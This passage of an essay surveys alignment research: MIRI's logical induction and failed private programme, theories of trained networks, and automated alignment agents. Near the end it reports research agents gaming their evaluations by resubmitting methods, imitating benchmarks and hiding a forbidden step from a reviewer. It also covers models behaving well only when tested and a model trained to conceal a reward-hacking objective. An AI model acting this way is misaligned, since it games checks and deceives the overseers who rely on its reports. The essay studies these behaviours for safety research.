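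Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices. Each day, their algorithm merges more traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. From this one criterion they derive many properties that earlier writers had asked for separately. For example, the probabilities become consistent in the limit, and the reasoner learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

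*Logical Induction* also acknowledges that its algorithm is "ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and doesn't decide what to think about. Its good properties hold only in the limit, or after a time for which the paper can give only poor bounds. Both the paper and a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), claim only a partial solution. One theorem shows that a market that is a logical inductor remains one even if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. No record of what an actual AI believed, however long, could therefore show whether it met the logical induction criterion.

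Soares considered logical induction an achievement because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of this kind. That seems a fair description of deconfusion, and logical induction is good mathematics. But it concerns beliefs and doesn't cover goals, and Omar, who expects scaling to work, is worried about goals. Language models have since become good at mathematics without logical induction, so AI companies didn't need that insight either.

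### New foundations, in private

In 2017 MIRI began shifting its main effort to new lines of research that grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. The most ambitious aim was an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand. In its 2018 update, MIRI described the method in general terms but kept the technical details private. Its staff built software to test their intuitions, and wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language whose programs resemble mathematical definitions. They often thought about the code in terms of type theory, the branch of logic that underlies how such languages catch errors.

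Soares was optimistic. None of the team expected the research to end soon, and some hoped it might eventually lead to ways of attacking every basic alignment problem. But he admitted that outsiders would probably see it as academic, and that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

At the end of 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the attempt to find new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others looked for something new. MIRI as a whole spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, roughly three times its planned budget for 2017.

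MIRI had been working on agent foundations alongside its newer programme, and it continued that work, although people sometimes say it gave it up in 2020. MIRI singled out two of its public results from that year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoning when none of the hypotheses an agent can consider is true, which is normal for an agent smaller than its world.

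MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and turned to policy in 2023, a change its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes as a major shift in focus. MIRI explained that it had grown more pessimistic about technical research, and that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than the other plans it knew of.

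### Why the programme failed

Soares couldn't tell whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Secrecy is another candidate.

The speed of AI progress explains the decision to stop better than it explains the lack of results. Soares wrote that part of the reason for losing hope was that the work was moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment looked. GPT-3 had come out seven months earlier, though he didn't mention it. Fast progress in AI could therefore have ended the programme even if its approach was sound.

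The most natural explanation for the slow pace is that the problem was hard. MIRI was looking for an optimisation method as widely applicable as gradient descent, but with much better alignment properties. Researchers had spent decades making gradient descent work well, with thousands of people trying variations and sharing the results. A small group would have needed a lot of luck to find such a method in three or four years.

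The theory may also have been wrong. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in it in 2020 and thought the problem might have been their approach to the research. Several of them had helped develop the theory, so their opinion is weak evidence for it. Outsiders can't check the theory because it is unpublished.

In 2018 MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to attract and assess researchers, to reduce useful feedback from outsiders, and to leave it with less to show donors. It accepted these drawbacks because its researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely in private. MIRI predicted that its research would go significantly faster overall. Nobody can say whether it did, since nobody ran the same programme in the open. MIRI's public work in those years didn't lead to a usable way of aligning an AI either,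 so openness alone would probably not have made the private work succeed, though outside critics might have found a flaw sooner.

MIRI's secrecy harmed everyone else more than it harmed MIRI. Christiano had hoped that even failed approaches would yield a clear account of why they failed. MIRI funded several years of attempts to replace gradient descent and must have learned something about what goes wrong, but few people outside MIRI know what it learned.

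Ruth, who thinks trained networks may be the wrong basis for a safe AGI, can quote Yudkowsky's 2008 rule that the failure of one design is little evidence about the thousands of others. The rule is true, but MIRI's attempt was probably the best-funded of its kind, and the people behind it believed in it. After 2020, Ruth needed a new candidate to replace trained networks.

### Theories about trained networks

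Other theorists have taken the opposite course and study the networks that gradient descent produces.

Singular learning theory, from the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures how simple a trained network is by how much its parameters can vary without making it much worse. Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

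where λ is called the learning coefficient. Take a network with a single parameter w. If the loss rises as w², the settings within ε of the minimum are those with |w| below ε^(1/2), so λ is one half. If the loss rises as w⁴, λ is one quarter, and many more settings do nearly as well. Given n training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the loss. With little data, a simple solution with a higher loss can win. As n grows the first term takes over, and the learner can switch quite suddenly to a more complex solution that fits better.

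Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, in work finalised in 2025, estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. Changes in the estimate divided training into stages that matched what the model was learning. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common phrases, then how to copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever came next. Also in 2025, Garrett Baker and colleagues calculated how parts of a network of that size would respond if its data shifted slightly towards legal text or computer code. The responses separated the parts that copy from those that store phrases. Both studies measured real networks, but the theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which gradient descent is not, and nobody knows how well its explanation carries over.

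Computational mechanics began in physics as a theory of what a perfect predictor has to remember. Imagine a hidden process with three states that emits a token each time it moves. An observer who sees only the tokens can't know the state, but can keep a list b of three probabilities. After seeing token x, the observer should update it to

b′ = bT⁽ˣ⁾ / sum(bT⁽ˣ⁾)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of each move that emits x. Every such list is a point in a triangle, and for some processes the points that an observer can reach form a fractal.

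In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict the next token in sequences from a process of this kind. A linear map from its internal activations reproduced the fractal. In 2025 Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues adjusted the equation to account for attention, which handles all positions at once, so a single layer can't update the list token by token. They could then predict in detail both the attention pattern and the shapes that appeared partway through the network. This is probably the clearest case so far of a theory that predicts what is inside a trained transformer. The method worked because they had written the hidden process themselves, which nobody can do for the text of the internet.

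John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions addresses a different worry, that a network might use concepts that don't translate into ours. In 2025 he and David Lorell published conditions under which a translation must exist. Suppose, for example, that someone rolls a biased die 2,000 times. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the second thousand rolls from seeing the first thousand, and anyone can work out the bias fairly well from either thousand alone.

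Suppose a person uses a concept A with the first property, and a network uses a concept B with the second. Once A is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But B can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone, with the same result. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So fixing A also fixes B, and the person's concept determines the network's. Wentworth and Lorell prove a version for cases where the properties hold only approximately, as they do for the die.

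This elegant result needs no assumption about how the network works inside, but it does assume that the person and the network make the same predictions about the data. Nobody has shown that the concepts most needed for alignment, such as honesty or harm, have these properties in a large language model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, wants to estimate how likely a network is to do something disastrous but too rare to appear in tests. Its proposed method, the heuristic argument, treats quantities as independent until someone finds a reason not to. If a disaster needs two internal conditions, each present for one input in a million, a first estimate is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹². A billion random tests would almost certainly miss it. If someone then finds that the two conditions tend to occur together, the estimate goes up.

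Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried something like this on small language models in a 2025 conference paper. They estimated the chance that a model would produce a particular token so rare that random sampling would miss it. One method fitted a distribution to the network's internal numbers and extrapolated it to the rare case, which is close to what ARC hopes to do. Another searched for inputs that produce the token and corrected the estimate for having searched. Both beat random sampling, but the search beat the extrapolation. ARC is continuing with its approach because a search fails when the dangerous input is as hard to find as a password.

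ARC's progress since then suggests how far it still has to go. In January 2026 it released a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks with lists of numbers. The largest one its researchers thought they more or less understood had 32 parameters. They had also worked hard on one with 432 parameters but failed to understand it.

All four programmes are trying to predict and explain networks that somebody else designed, so they don't need AI companies to change their methods, whereas MIRI's would have. The success of scaling has given them networks to study, but so far their clearest results concern networks or processes thousands of times simpler than the ones those companies sell.

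### Automated alignment research

Experimenters have moved faster, partly because AI systems now do some of the work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains models to be less sycophantic, less politically biased and harder to trick, with little human help. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports that the company's agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This task is a stand-in for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI smarter than people.

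The most extensive test came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten known failures, including deception (stating something the model privately knows to be false), sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. It could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use any test questions. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

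closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 40% to 91% has closed 85% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

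For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested further kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always helped in Petri, a test in which another AI holds a multi-turn conversation with the model and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 alignment researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the people closed 20%. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

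Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The people submitted one idea and never saw it tested, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. A researcher with 150 tries might have done much better. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, and Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, so in practice nobody would give a person 150 tries.

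Monitoring caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but monitoring may have missed others.

### What fixing known failures can test

Theorists object that none of this tests their claim about alignment, because everyone already knew about the ten failures and could measure them. They claim that people don't understand what it means for a network to have a goal, and so can't tell whether a very capable one has the right goal. A system clever enough to recognise a test could pass every benchmark for deception by behaving well only when tested. MIRI has said that most of the field works on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties" or assumes those difficulties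 away.

One finding of the August study supports the theorists. When agents improved a model on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Improvements carried over only when the agents had several different measures of the same failure, and there are no measures of a failure that nobody has thought of.

Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They chose measurable failures partly because automated research is riskier when people can't easily check the results and an agent's mistakes could go unnoticed. Their title also limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, although the version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In one trial, an agent retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, bringing it close to the released model's alignment scores. Chen and colleagues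 warn that this covers only the ten failures, not alignment as a whole.

Experimenters answer that the fixes generalised further than the theorists' objection implies, because the models improved on a hidden benchmark and in open-ended conversation, which they shouldn't have done if they had merely learned to pass certain tests. Experimenters can add that cheap agents free people to work on the harder problems, and that the theorists haven't proposed a test that a current system could pass or fail. I find the last point the strongest, since a claim that no experiment can count against is hard to use when deciding what to do.

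An experiment from 2025 came closer to testing the alignment claim. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score AI answers, and to avoid admitting that this was its objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, using a mixture of conversation with the model, searches of its training data and tools for reading its internal activations. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, didn't find the objective.

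Both sides can use this result. The fourth team's failure fits the theorists' view that good behaviour is poor evidence about goals. The other three succeeded using experimental tools, without a general theory of what a goal is. But the researchers had planted the objective themselves, so they knew there was something to find and could check the answer. The model was also far less capable than the systems the theorists have in mind.
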